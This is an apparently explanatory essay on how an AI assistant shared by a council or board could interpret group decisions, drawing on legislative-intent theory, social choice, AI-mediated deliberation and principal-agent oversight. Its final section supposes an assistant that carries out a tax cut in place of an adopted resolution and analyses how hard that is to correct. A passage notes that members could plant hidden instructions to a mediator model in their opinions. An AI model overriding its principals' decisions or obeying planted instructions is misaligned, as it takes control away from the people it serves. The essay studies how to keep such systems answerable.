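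*Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (Tan, 2024) quotes and disputes Shepsle's conclusion that legislative intent is "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". Tan points out that the mathematical problems of voting also affect elections and courts, yet few people conclude that a court with several judges decides nothing. Doerfler reports another reply, from the linguist Timothy Grinsell, that one person's judgments can also cycle when they combine several criteria, as judgments of who is "healthy" do, but nobody doubts that individuals have intentions.

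Shepsle's argument is stronger against guesses about the leftover $10,000 than against the resolution itself. Ana and Chloe did vote to build a library, whatever their reasons and whatever else might have won. *Legislative Intent* (McNollgast, 1994) compares a law to a contract between a union and an employer. The contract that the union's members approved has a meaning even if a majority would have preferred another one that nobody offered them.

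### Members whose assent was necessary

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who write together as McNollgast, treat a law as a bargain among the people who passed it. They would fill its gaps as courts fill gaps in contracts, by asking what the parties would have agreed to. The most important parties are the pivotal ones, who could have stopped the bill or made it harder to pass. In the US Congress, these include committee chairs, party leaders, the moderates whose votes a bill needs and usually the president. Members who opposed the bill in the key votes were not parties to the bargain.

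The library needed both Ana's and Chloe's votes on the council. Both prefer books to roads, so their bargain presumably didn't include road repairs, even though Ana and Ben would now choose roads over a refund. This rules out spending the $10,000 on roads but leaves open the choice between books, which Ana prefers, and a refund, which Chloe prefers.

McNollgast also explain that a statement is good evidence of a bargain if making it took effort or if colleagues can punish the speaker for lying. Much of the official record of Congress meets neither condition. Representative Heckler, for example, once inserted a speech in which the author admitted to being back in the office, typing it. But the floor manager, who steers a bill through debate for the majority, risks losing that position by misrepresenting the bill to colleagues.

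They illustrate the value of such evidence with a calculation. A judge thinks one reading of a law has a 40% chance of being right and three others have 20% each. The judge then learns that the floor manager endorsed one of the less likely readings. If floor managers are right nine times out of ten, the probability of that reading rises to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

and the probability of the judge's original favorite falls to 15%. But if the floor managers of the two chambers gave different answers, neither answer would be more likely right than wrong.

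Judges don't always use the record this carefully. In 1972, a federal judge ruled that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required states to protect areas with clean air from significant deterioration. McNollgast argue that the ruling relied on cheap talk, including statements by officials who faced no penalty for being wrong. The judge also cited part of a Senate report but left out a passage that allowed exceptions.

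The council's assistant has an advantage over any judge because it can be present before the vote. Suppose Chloe asks what will happen to any savings, and Ana, who proposed the resolution, replies that residents will get them back. A judge reading the minutes years later would have to decide how much weight to give that answer. The assistant can suggest adding Ana's answer to the resolution before the council votes.

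### Decisions instead of intentions

*A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (Nourse, 2012) proposes asking what Congress decided rather than what it intended. Lawyers already treat the US Supreme Court this way. They follow its rulings without looking for an intention that all nine justices share, and they don't mistake a dissent for the court's opinion.

Nourse recommends reading the record by the legislature's own rules, starting from the last relevant decision about the text and working backward, because later decisions replace earlier ones. The best evidence is the material closest to that decision and most specific to the question. Statements by the losing side are not an authoritative guide to what the law means.

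Conference committees, which reconcile the House and Senate versions of a bill, may not change text that both chambers have already agreed on. If a committee adds an ambiguous phrase to such text, Nourse would therefore read the phrase as making no substantive change. Doerfler accepts this example because both chambers adopted the rule, but objects that most of Nourse's other examples rely on reports and speeches that Congress never voted to make binding.

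This approach also gives members less reason to manipulate the record. If Ben knows the assistant will ignore the losing side's account of the library resolution, he gains nothing by telling the meeting that any savings will go to roads. This matters more for an AI assistant than for a judge, because the assistant may read every transcript and email the members produce.

The approach assumes that the text is the decision, which the people who write laws might dispute. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members who help draft legislation. The staff thought committee reports were at least as important as the text in shaping how legislators understand a bill. Manning replies in *Inside Congress's Mind* that legislators still vote on the text, and thinks surveys can't settle whether the text or the report should count as the decision, because the answer depends on a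 view of how government should work. A judge has to supply that view, but the council can settle the question for its own assistant by passing a rule.

### Whether a group can have an intention

Doerfler agrees with Shepsle that the intent of Congress is a fiction, but thinks the usual explanation is wrong. Two strangers may walk side by side through a park, each intending to walk there, without intending to walk together. If two friends plan a trip and leave the destination to one of them, their plan can include a place the other has never considered. Adding up individual wishes is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared intention.

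According to Doerfler, Congress has no delegate like a company's general counsel, but it commits itself to some meanings by formal votes. The Dictionary Act, for example, defines common terms for all federal laws, and many statutes have their own definitions. For everything else, Doerfler recommends reading a law as though it had a single author, using only information that both legislators and the public could be expected to have.

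The legal philosopher Richard Ekins argues that a legislature can have a real intention as a group. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains that he distinguishes a legislature's standing intention from its particular ones. All members, including those who vote no, share the standing intention to make law by the agreed procedure. The proposal before them supplies the particular intention. Ben opposed the library but accepts that a majority vote decides, so on this view the plan in the resolution is the council's plan. The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* quotes Ekins's description of this plan as "the plan that the bill sets out for the community".

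Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, doubt that real legislators all share even the standing intention Ekins describes, to make law for the common good. Some may never have thought about it. Collins and Tan instead treat the legislature as an agent whose point of view comes from its procedures and everything it has committed itself to over time. The meaning of a new law then depends on how it fits with those commitments, and may differ from what any current member thinks it means.

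In his solo article, Tan defends a simpler theory, in which the legislature intends whatever a large enough share of its members intend. Many members know little about the bills they vote on, but Tan argues that they may knowingly defer to better-informed colleagues. For example, a marketing committee might approve a slogan that a small team presented with a strategy. The team's strategy then explains what the committee meant by the slogan.

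Tan's approach can settle how to use the $10,000 only if Ana and Chloe had the same use in mind or deferred to someone who had one. Probably neither had thought about it, which a review in Jotwell calls the "no mind" problem. Collins and Tan's approach could still give an answer. If the council has an old rule that unspent project money goes into a reserve fund, the assistant can apply it without knowing what anyone thought about savings on the library.

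### Boards and legislatures

Doerfler's argument implies that a company board is easier to serve than a legislature, because boards routinely delegate. If the board has put Ben in charge of choosing a supplier, the assistant can treat Ben's specifications as the company's. Similarly, McNollgast note that when two companies dispute a contract, courts usually look at what the chief negotiators said, regardless of what any particular shareholder thought.

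But delegation covers only what the board has handed over. Ben's views would bind the assistant on suppliers but not on dividends. The assistant also shouldn't infer a delegation from someone's influence or expertise. Doerfler makes a similar objection to scholars who assume that Congress has accepted its committees' explanations just because the committees do most of the drafting.

A council can choose to be more like a board by voting that the explanatory note attached to a resolution is binding, or that the resolution's proposer may settle minor details. Without such a vote, the assistant should treat a note or a remark by the proposer as background. Ana, Ben and Chloe can also clarify what they meant when they meet again next month. Courts rarely have this option, because the coalition behind an old statute may have left office long ago.

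### Inconsistent judgments

An AI that reads only a group's formal decisions may still find contradictory instructions. The decisions can conflict even if each member is consistent and the group's preferences contain no cycle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the directors of a company that is considering a contract with a supplier. They agree that the company should sign if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is affordable.

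| Director | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price affordable? | Should the company sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board finds that the supplier is reliable and the price affordable, but refuses to sign. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit named its general form the discursive dilemma.

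In 2002, Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered procedures that turn the members' judgments into judgments for the group, and set four conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of consistent judgments that the members might hold.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, and never contradicts itself.
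- Anonymity: every member's judgments count equally.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure meets all four conditions if a group of two or more members must judge each of two independent premises, and also whether both are true.

The directors' case shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the board accepts a proposition can depend only on how many directors accept it. Exactly two directors accept each of three propositions: that the supplier is reliable, that the price is affordable, and that these are not both true. The board must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all would be contradictory, and so would rejecting them all, because the board would then hold that the supplier is unreliable and the price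 too high, but also that the supplier is reliable and the price affordable.

List and Pettit's theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns judgments about what is true, not rankings of options. It therefore applies to a board whose members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts.

### Voting on reasons or on results

The board can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote on the two premises, reliability and price, and the results determine whether the company signs. This gives up systematicity, because the directors don't vote on the conclusion itself. Here the company would sign, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

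Now suppose the contract must also arrive in time for the summer, and each director doubts a different one of the three requirements. Every requirement passes by 2 to 1, so the company signs a contract that all three directors oppose. Directors also have a reason to misreport their judgments. In the original case, Ben could stop the contract by voting that the supplier is unreliable, even though he believes it is reliable.

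A conclusion-based procedure has the directors vote only on whether to sign. The company then refuses the contract, as two directors want, but the board takes no position on the reasons. This gives up the requirement that the group take a position on every proposition. It also leaves the assistant with little guidance if the supplier returns with a lower price. The new price might satisfy Ben, who would then join Ana in supporting the contract, but the assistant would have only a record of the refusal.

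In a sequential procedure, the directors vote on the propositions in order, and skip any that their earlier answers have already settled. Nourse cites List and Pettit's discussion of such procedures as evidence that legislative rules can make a group's decisions coherent. The decisions are coherent, but they depend on the order:

| Order of questions | Answers by vote | Answer that follows |
|---|---|---|
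| Reliable, affordable, sign | reliable, affordable | sign |
| Sign, reliable, affordable | don't sign, reliable | not affordable |
| Sign, affordable, reliable | don't sign, affordable | not reliable |

Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore decide whether the company signs and, if it refuses, which of two reasons it gives, even though a majority rejects each of them. Requiring all three votes for every answer would also avoid contradictions, but in this case the board would reach no conclusion on any question.

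A premise-based procedure suits routine decisions, such as whether an invoice meets the conditions for payment, because the assistant can apply the same findings to many cases. For a single large contract, the directors would probably care more about the result than about having consistent reasons, so a direct vote on the contract seems better. The board should choose the procedure before anyone knows how the directors will vote, because Ana would gain from one procedure and Ben and Chloe from the other.

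### Law as a model for reading instructions

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that AI developers should use the methods law has developed for reading written instructions to train assistants. Earlier scholars mostly treated law as a way to penalize an AI system's mistakes. Boeglin thinks it can also be used to teach AI systems, because statutes and court decisions contain many worked examples of how to serve someone else faithfully.

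Boeglin describes a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for what turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, but an equally good one in neighboring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Following the instruction literally would mean booking the expensive room. A legally trained assistant would also consider the user's past bookings, normal commercial practice and the terms that contracts usually imply.

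ChatGPT currently asks the user before taking any consequential step. Boeglin thinks this is wise for now but doubts it can last, because users can't always answer and an assistant that keeps asking isn't very useful. Asking is even harder when the principal is a council, because three members may give three different answers and only a vote at the next meeting can settle the matter.

Boeglin argues from legal doctrine and doesn't show how well current models would apply these methods to a resolution. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best models usually followed checkable instructions, but interpreting a resolution with a gap in it is a different kind of problem.

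Even a perfectly obedient assistant can go wrong if it relies on the text alone. Law & Liberty recounts a hypothetical law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Read literally, it covers a passenger who nods off while waiting for a train. Ekins would excuse the passenger because the legislature took for granted the usual rule that a crime requires a voluntary act. Doerfler cites a real law that requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Everyone understands this to mean a declaration for the current conflict, not the 1941 declaration against Japan.

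Drafting mistakes raise the same problem. Suppose the council orders a payment of $800,000 to the library's builder, although the bid and all the council's papers put the price at $80,000. *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism* (Goldsworthy, 2021) argues that people who deny that a legislature intends anything beyond enacting a text can't consistently use context to correct such errors. The assistant must understand the council's purpose at least well enough to notice that something is wrong.

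It doesn't follow that the assistant should correct the figure and pay. It could freely use context as a reason to stop and check, but spend money only when a written text supports it. Stopping also causes problems, especially if the builder is waiting, so the council might let the assistant pay any amount that every reading of the resolution supports, which in this case would be $80,000.

### Rules for the council's assistant

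The council could turn these ideas into standing instructions.

| Situation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A member expresses a wish in a meeting or message | Records it, but doesn't treat it as an order |
| An adopted resolution clearly covers the case | Carries it out |
| The resolution has a gap that a standing rule covers | Applies the rule and tells all three members |
| No rule covers the gap, and the action is cheap and reversible | Chooses the reading closest to the text and tells all three members |
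| No rule covers the gap, and the action is costly or hard to reverse | Asks the council |
| The text appears to contain a mistake | Does only what is beyond dispute and asks the council |

A resolution counts only if the council adopted it by its own rules, with enough members present and enough votes. Two members who send the assistant identical messages have not passed a resolution, even though they would win a vote. This matters even on a council of three, because a meeting gives Ben, the third member, notice and a chance to offer an amendment, which might change the result.

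When two resolutions conflict, the later one should usually prevail. Suppose the council funds the library in March, and in June Ben and Chloe pass a tax cut that uses the same money. No member has changed their mind, but the June vote is a valid decision and the assistant should follow it. If the assistant has already signed a contract with a builder, it can't carry out the tax cut without breaking the contract, so it should ask the council what to do. If the council passed both resolutions at the same meeting, the assistant should also ask, because the order may have been an accident.

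A later resolution shouldn't always override a standing rule. Suppose a rule requires two bids for any payment over $50,000, and the council votes 2 to 1 to pay the builder $80,000 after receiving only one. If two votes are enough to suspend the rule, the assistant could reasonably treat the resolution as an exception. If suspending it takes all three votes, the assistant should wait for a second bid. Otherwise, two members could get around the higher threshold by ignoring it.

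The directors' votes contradict each other. The vote not to sign the contract is an instruction, while the votes on reliability and price are findings. The assistant should therefore leave the contract unsigned, even if it concludes that the findings require a signature. It should point out the contradiction to the directors and avoid relying on either finding in later decisions until they resolve it.

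If the assistant asks the council what to do with the leftover $10,000, the two options it presents affect the result, because each pair has a different winner. A council that expects such questions could decide in advance that unspent money stays in reserve until a resolution moves it. The assistant could then follow that rule while the members argue, without having to choose which two options to present.

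## Helping the members reach agreement

A vote on the spare money would be easier if the council's members disagreed less. An assistant might help before the vote by organizing a discussion, which could change what the members want, or by drafting a proposal that more of them can accept.

### How discussion can end a cycle

Discussion can end a cycle without producing unanimity, by making the members' preferences single-peaked along one shared line. With an odd number of members, the median member's favorite option then beats every other option, as the median amount did when the council voted on roads alone.

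In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) use "meta-agreement" to mean agreement about what is at stake in a choice, rather than about which option is best. In their example, people discussing power plants first settle on a question, such as how much to pay for cleaner electricity. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Each person then picks a favorite and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

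The library, roads and the tax cut don't currently fit on one line, because whichever goes in the middle is somebody's last choice. But suppose the members agree that the question is how much the town should commit to. A library needs a building and permanent staff, road repairs are a one-time cost, and a tax cut commits the town to nothing. That puts roads in the middle, so Chloe, who wants the tax cut, has a reason to prefer roads to the library. If she swaps those two in her ranking, roads beat both other budgets.

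Other questions would also end the cycle. In each row of the table, one member swaps their second and last choices.

| Question the members agree on | Order of the budgets | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much should the town take on? | L, R, T | Chloe | R |
| How basic is the service? | R, L, T | Ben | L |
| Should the money favor people who drive? | L, T, R | Ana | T |

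All three questions are reasonable, and each produces a different winner. A mediator who suggests how to think about the choice can therefore influence the outcome as much as a chair who sets the order of votes.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the theory with data from nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, invite them to a weekend of moderated discussions and question sessions with experts, and then repeat the survey. The samples ranged from 132 to 343 people, and the issues included electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

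For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the rankings of the most people and calculated the share of people it fitted. With three options and no ties, that share is always at least two thirds, and the council's share is exactly two thirds. The minimum falls as the number of options grows, so the changes in the table are more informative than the starting levels.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
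|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 points |
| A great deal | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 points |

Across all thirteen issues, the average rise was 10.1 points. The largest rise, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether neighboring towns should share property tax revenue. Half the participants discussed this issue first and half discussed it second. In both groups, most or all of the rise came when they discussed the issue, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the rise.

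The rise didn't come from agreement on the best option, which, by List and colleagues' measure, increased on only four issues and fell slightly on average. Learning seems to have mattered more. On the ten issues with enough data, the share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5.2 points among the rest.

But all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion. The polls therefore show groups moving further from a cycle, but no case of discussion ending one. The winner changed on eight issues, so discussion can alter a decision even when there is no cycle to remove.

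A council's main budget dispute is probably like the issues that had already received a lot of attention. If Ana campaigned for the library, another evening of discussion may not change how she sees it. Discussion could even make things worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, ran computer simulations in which deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions.

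### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator can work on the proposal as well as on the members' opinions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities described in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, using this procedure:

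1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner.
4. The system repeats this process until it has several winning drafts. The group members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
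5. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The second model is a reward model, which the developers trained on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry method. According to the LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, it scores a draft for one person at a time, using that person's written opinion. The members' preferences stay separate until the voting rule combines them, whereas ordinary reward training blends preferences into a single score.

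### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule for two votes. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the first vote chooses among 16 drafts using predicted rankings, and the second chooses among four winning drafts using the members' own rankings. Majority preferences can form a cycle in either vote.

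The Schulze rule starts with a majority vote between every pair of options. It then finds chains of wins, such as L beating R and R beating T. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, measured here by the number of votes in favor. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

Suppose a council of nine is choosing among L, R and T. Four members prefer L to R to T, three prefer R to T to L, and two prefer T to L to R. L beats R by 6 to 3, R beats T by 7 to 2, and T beats L by 5 to 4.

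| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | L beats R: 6 | R beats T, T beats L: 5 | L |
| L and T | L beats R, R beats T: 6 | T beats L: 5 | L |
| R and T | R beats T: 7 | T beats L, L beats R: 5 | R |

L wins, even though five of the nine members prefer T to L. In a cycle of three options, the rule in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

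On the three-member council, every majority in the cycle is 2 to 1, so L, R and T tie and something else has to break the tie. A group of five has the same problem if its three leading options form a cycle and nobody ranks two of them equally. Each person can agree with at most two of the three majorities in the cycle, so the majorities have at most ten votes in total. Each majority needs at least three votes, so at least two of them must be 3 to 2, and no single majority is the narrowest.

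The mixed package (M) can't win under the Schulze rule, because it doesn't beat L, R or T, either directly or through a chain of wins. A mediator that applied the rule to the council's real rankings would therefore never recommend M, the only budget that all three members prefer to last year's (S).

### What the 2024 study found

Tessler and colleagues ran several experiments with a total of 5,734 people in the UK. In one, they formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but the researchers taught them to write group statements and offered a large bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original in about two thirds of cases.

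The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. An exploratory analysis found a similar change when human mediators wrote the winning statement, so the increase in agreement may have come more from the process than from the machine.

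Revision also gave minorities more influence. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated the minority's weight in each statement from where the text fell between the two sides. That weight was 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones.

In a final experiment, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. The researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions, but views on Brexit didn't move.

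These results are a poor guide to what current AI models can do, because the machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. They also don't show that mediation can end a dispute like the council's. The agreement scores came from yes-or-no questions, on which majorities can't cycle. And Tessler and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of "settled disagreement", in which people endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement.

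### Objections to the design

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, had already proposed using AI-assisted deliberation to align powerful AI systems with what humanity wants, but they took no position on the right way to combine people's judgments. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze rule is the wrong choice for the Habermas Machine's purpose because it lets a slight majority override a minority. The minority's influence in the 2024 study was an average, which doesn't protect any particular group.

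The designers chose the rule partly because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues describe a case in which this property backfires. A model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The insult wins if voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable.

They would instead use Moulin's original method for letting groups block options. On the council, this leaves only M, because the three members together can also block S. Dong and colleagues' version kept S because every member found it acceptable. Chooi and colleagues ran tests using preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. In these tests, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that did badly by Moulin's standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, though less well when the developers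 hadn't tuned them to the population.

Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that discussion depends on. The Habermas Machine's users never talk to one another directly, so this is a reasonable concern for a council, whose members have to work together after the vote.

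People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. The study didn't test how well AI facilitates.

### A facilitator for groups dividing money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the council's situation, because groups of three had to divide real money. The 879 participants helped allocate $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members proposed individual allocations among three of the charities, discussed them by text for five minutes and then made their final allocations. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

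The first study compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 225 groups, compared rounds without a facilitator to rounds in which a model either summarized the discussion or asked questions to improve it. Neither study found a statistically significant improvement in agreement. The median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100, which left little room for improvement.

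The facilitators affected where the money went. Compared with discussions without a facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. On a budget of $90,000, a shift of 5.5 points would move about $5,000. The transcripts suggest this happened because facilitators repeated the splits that participants had proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more important. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so a new experiment should test the finding.

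Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were no more evenly spread among group members than before, and people wrote slightly fewer of them. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". A council therefore shouldn't judge its assistant by how fair the meetings feel. Instead, it could compare the members' positions before and after each discussion, and hold some discussions without the assistant to see whether the results differ.

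The participants were strangers who had a reason to agree and no districts to represent. Councillors would probably disagree more at the start, which would leave more room for a facilitator to help. They would also have more reason to notice if the facilitator moved money away from their own projects.

People may also accept quite different compromises depending on which model drafts them. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), pairs of students reached agreement with the help of three models. ChatGPT 4.0's proposals stayed close to the students' original positions, while those from AI21 Jamba and Mistral Large 2 moved further away. The study was small and measured only the similarity of the texts.

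### Drafting a position from the record

Discussion takes time. *Habermolt* notes that even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the debate develops. An assistant could instead draft a group's position from its members' past statements and votes.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tried this with Swiss political parties. The system used parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023 to build an AI agent for each lawmaker. It then drafted party statements on twelve legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. For each project, an agent's position had to match its lawmaker's recorded vote.

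A mediator model wrote four drafts of a party statement, and every agent commented on each one. Software turned the comments into ratings from 1 to 5 and adopted the draft with the highest average. The mediator then used the feedback to write four more, for five rounds in all. To measure how well a statement covered a party's internal views, Gudiño-Rosero divided the party's lawmakers into factions and counted the factions whose agents rated it at least 3.75 on average.

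The drafts often covered more of a party's views than its official press releases did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. But the ratings came from the agents, and a lawmaker might disagree with their own agent. The comparison also favors the drafts, because the system revised them to suit the agents, while a party writes a press release to persuade voters.

Averaging ratings can give a different result from the Schulze rule. On the council, averaging would favor M, which has the highest total value. Members would also have the same reasons to exaggerate as with any other sum of ratings. They could also hide instructions to the model in their written opinions. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation in the UK and found that reasoning made models more resistant to them.

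### Agreement on words

A mediator that looks for broad support may find it by being vague. For example, all three council members might endorse the statement "The council will invest in the services residents value while keeping taxes affordable." Ana could take it as support for the library, Ben for roads and Chloe for a tax cut. The assistant couldn't use the statement to decide what to fund, and the members would resume their argument as soon as somebody proposed a budget.

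*Agora* includes a way to detect such statements. Its scoring guide for consensus statements covers validity, specificity, justification and whether a statement acknowledges different perspectives, and is based partly on a method for judging how specific a law is. Scores from Anthropic's Claude agreed closely with those of two human coders (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). An assistant could use a similar check to reject vague drafts. For the council, a simpler test would be whether the statement names an amount, a purpose and a date.

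Vague wording can be useful. The members might agree that the town should keep its library open but disagree about a new building, and recording this would narrow the dispute. The danger is treating such a statement as authority to act, so the council's assistant should label it a summary of the discussion and wait for a resolution before spending anything.

Proposing a specific compromise can also give the drafter power. The LessWrong explainer describes a session in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The machine proposed that the government should encourage voting without forcing anyone, an option none of them had suggested. This could help, since the members may have overlooked a good option. But whoever adds an option can change the result, so the assistant should mark which parts of a draft it added.

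### Whether to press for the mixed package

M is an obvious option for a mediator to propose, but the assistant could not truthfully tell the council that M is "what everyone wants", because Ana, for example, prefers both L and R to M.

Whether M is a good compromise for Ana depends on what she expects to happen without it. If she thinks L, R and T are equally likely, she should accept M, just as she would prefer it to the lottery. If she expects to get L half the time and R or T a quarter of the time each, she should refuse, because her average without M is 6.75 and M gives her 6. All three members might accept M while the outcome is uncertain, but a member who learns that they will control the agenda has less reason to compromise.

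Whether the assistant should press for M also depends on how much time is left. Early in the year, pressing for M could discourage Ana and Chloe from passing L, as they are entitled to do. If the deadline is an hour away and the council has passed nothing, S is the likely outcome, and every member would be better off with M. The assistant should then make sure that M is on the ballot. In Ali's voting games, language models often failed to put a compromise on the ballot.

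If all three members agree to M, they would also need a rule that reopening the decision takes three votes. Otherwise, Ana and Chloe could replace M with L at the next meeting.

The assistant could suggest M without trying to persuade the members to choose it. It would tell them that all three prefer M to S, that M would lose to L, R or T, and that M will last only if they agree to protect it. It should give all three the same information at the same time. If it told Ana privately that Ben was ready to settle for M, she could use this to hold out for the library.

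## Keeping a shared assistant answerable to the whole body

After the council agrees on what the assistant should do, it still has to make sure the assistant does it. A single employer can order an agent to stop doing the wrong thing, but the council needs enough votes to make a correction, and some members may prefer the mistake to the original decision.

### How much room a divided council leaves

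In the usual model, the agent acts first, and the people it answers to then decide whether to overturn the result. The agent can safely choose any policy in the core, which is the set of policies that no group with enough votes would agree to replace. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott applied this idea in 1996 to US agencies, which answer to the president and both chambers of Congress. Any rule that enlarges the core gives the agent more discretion.

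Suppose the council is deciding only how much to spend on roads. As before, Ana wants $20,000, Chloe wants $50,000 and Ben wants $80,000. The council adopts $50,000, but the assistant spends a different amount.

| What a correction requires | Amounts the council won't correct |
|---|---|
| Two votes, and any member may propose it | $50,000 only |
| Two votes, but only if Ana puts the subject on the agenda | $0 to $50,000 |
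| Three votes | $20,000 to $80,000 |

In the second case, Ana knows that a vote would return spending to $50,000. She prefers any smaller amount, so she keeps spending off the agenda. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan made the same point about Congress in a 1989 chapter. According to Wikisum's summary, *Congressional influence on administrative agencies*, an agency may not fear new legislation if it knows that its committee is sympathetic.

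A three-vote rule would stop two members from reopening the mixed package (M), but it would also make many of the assistant's mistakes harder to correct. The council could therefore require three votes to change a decision and only two to order the assistant to follow it. Two members might abuse the lower threshold by calling a change of policy a correction, so the order should cite the text of the original resolution.

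### Why a correction may not restore the decision

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) shows that a legislature may be unable to restore its original policy even if it notices the agent's mistake immediately. In the paper's example, one of three legislators makes all the proposals under a closed rule. The five budgets give the same result.

Suppose Ana is the sole convener and the council has adopted the library (L) with her vote and Chloe's. The assistant carries out the tax cut (T) instead. Chloe now has her favorite budget and won't help restore L. Only roads (R) can beat T, so Ana proposes R and passes it with Ben's vote. R is worth 7 to Ana and 0 to Chloe, while L was worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Chloe. The assistant's mistake has hurt both members of the original majority, although nobody's preferences have changed.

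A second vote could repair the damage, because Ana and Chloe both prefer L to R. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on there being only one round of correction. But before a second vote, the assistant may already have mailed refunds or signed a road contract.

They also consider a policy that needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. If each one's preferred policy is a point on a map, the three points form a triangle. The agency carrying out the policy can move it anywhere inside the triangle without being overruled, because any change from there would make at least one of the three worse off. If the agency moves the policy outside the triangle, all three can agree on a correction. But they then bargain from the agency's policy instead of the old status quo, so they are unlikely to arrive at their original agreement.

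Their main case is air pollution law. They argue that after the courts required states to protect areas that already had clean air, the coalition behind the 1970 Clean Air Act could not restore its original bargain. In 1977 Congress instead changed how the Environmental Protection Agency makes rules, requiring the agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its reasons more clearly.

Someone who can act alone doesn't have this difficulty. The president can fire the heads of many agencies without asking Congress. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed federal executives and found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees oversaw an agency. A town clerk who can change the assistant's settings without a vote could likewise have more control over it than the three councillors. The council could allow the clerk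 to stop the assistant but not to give it a new task.

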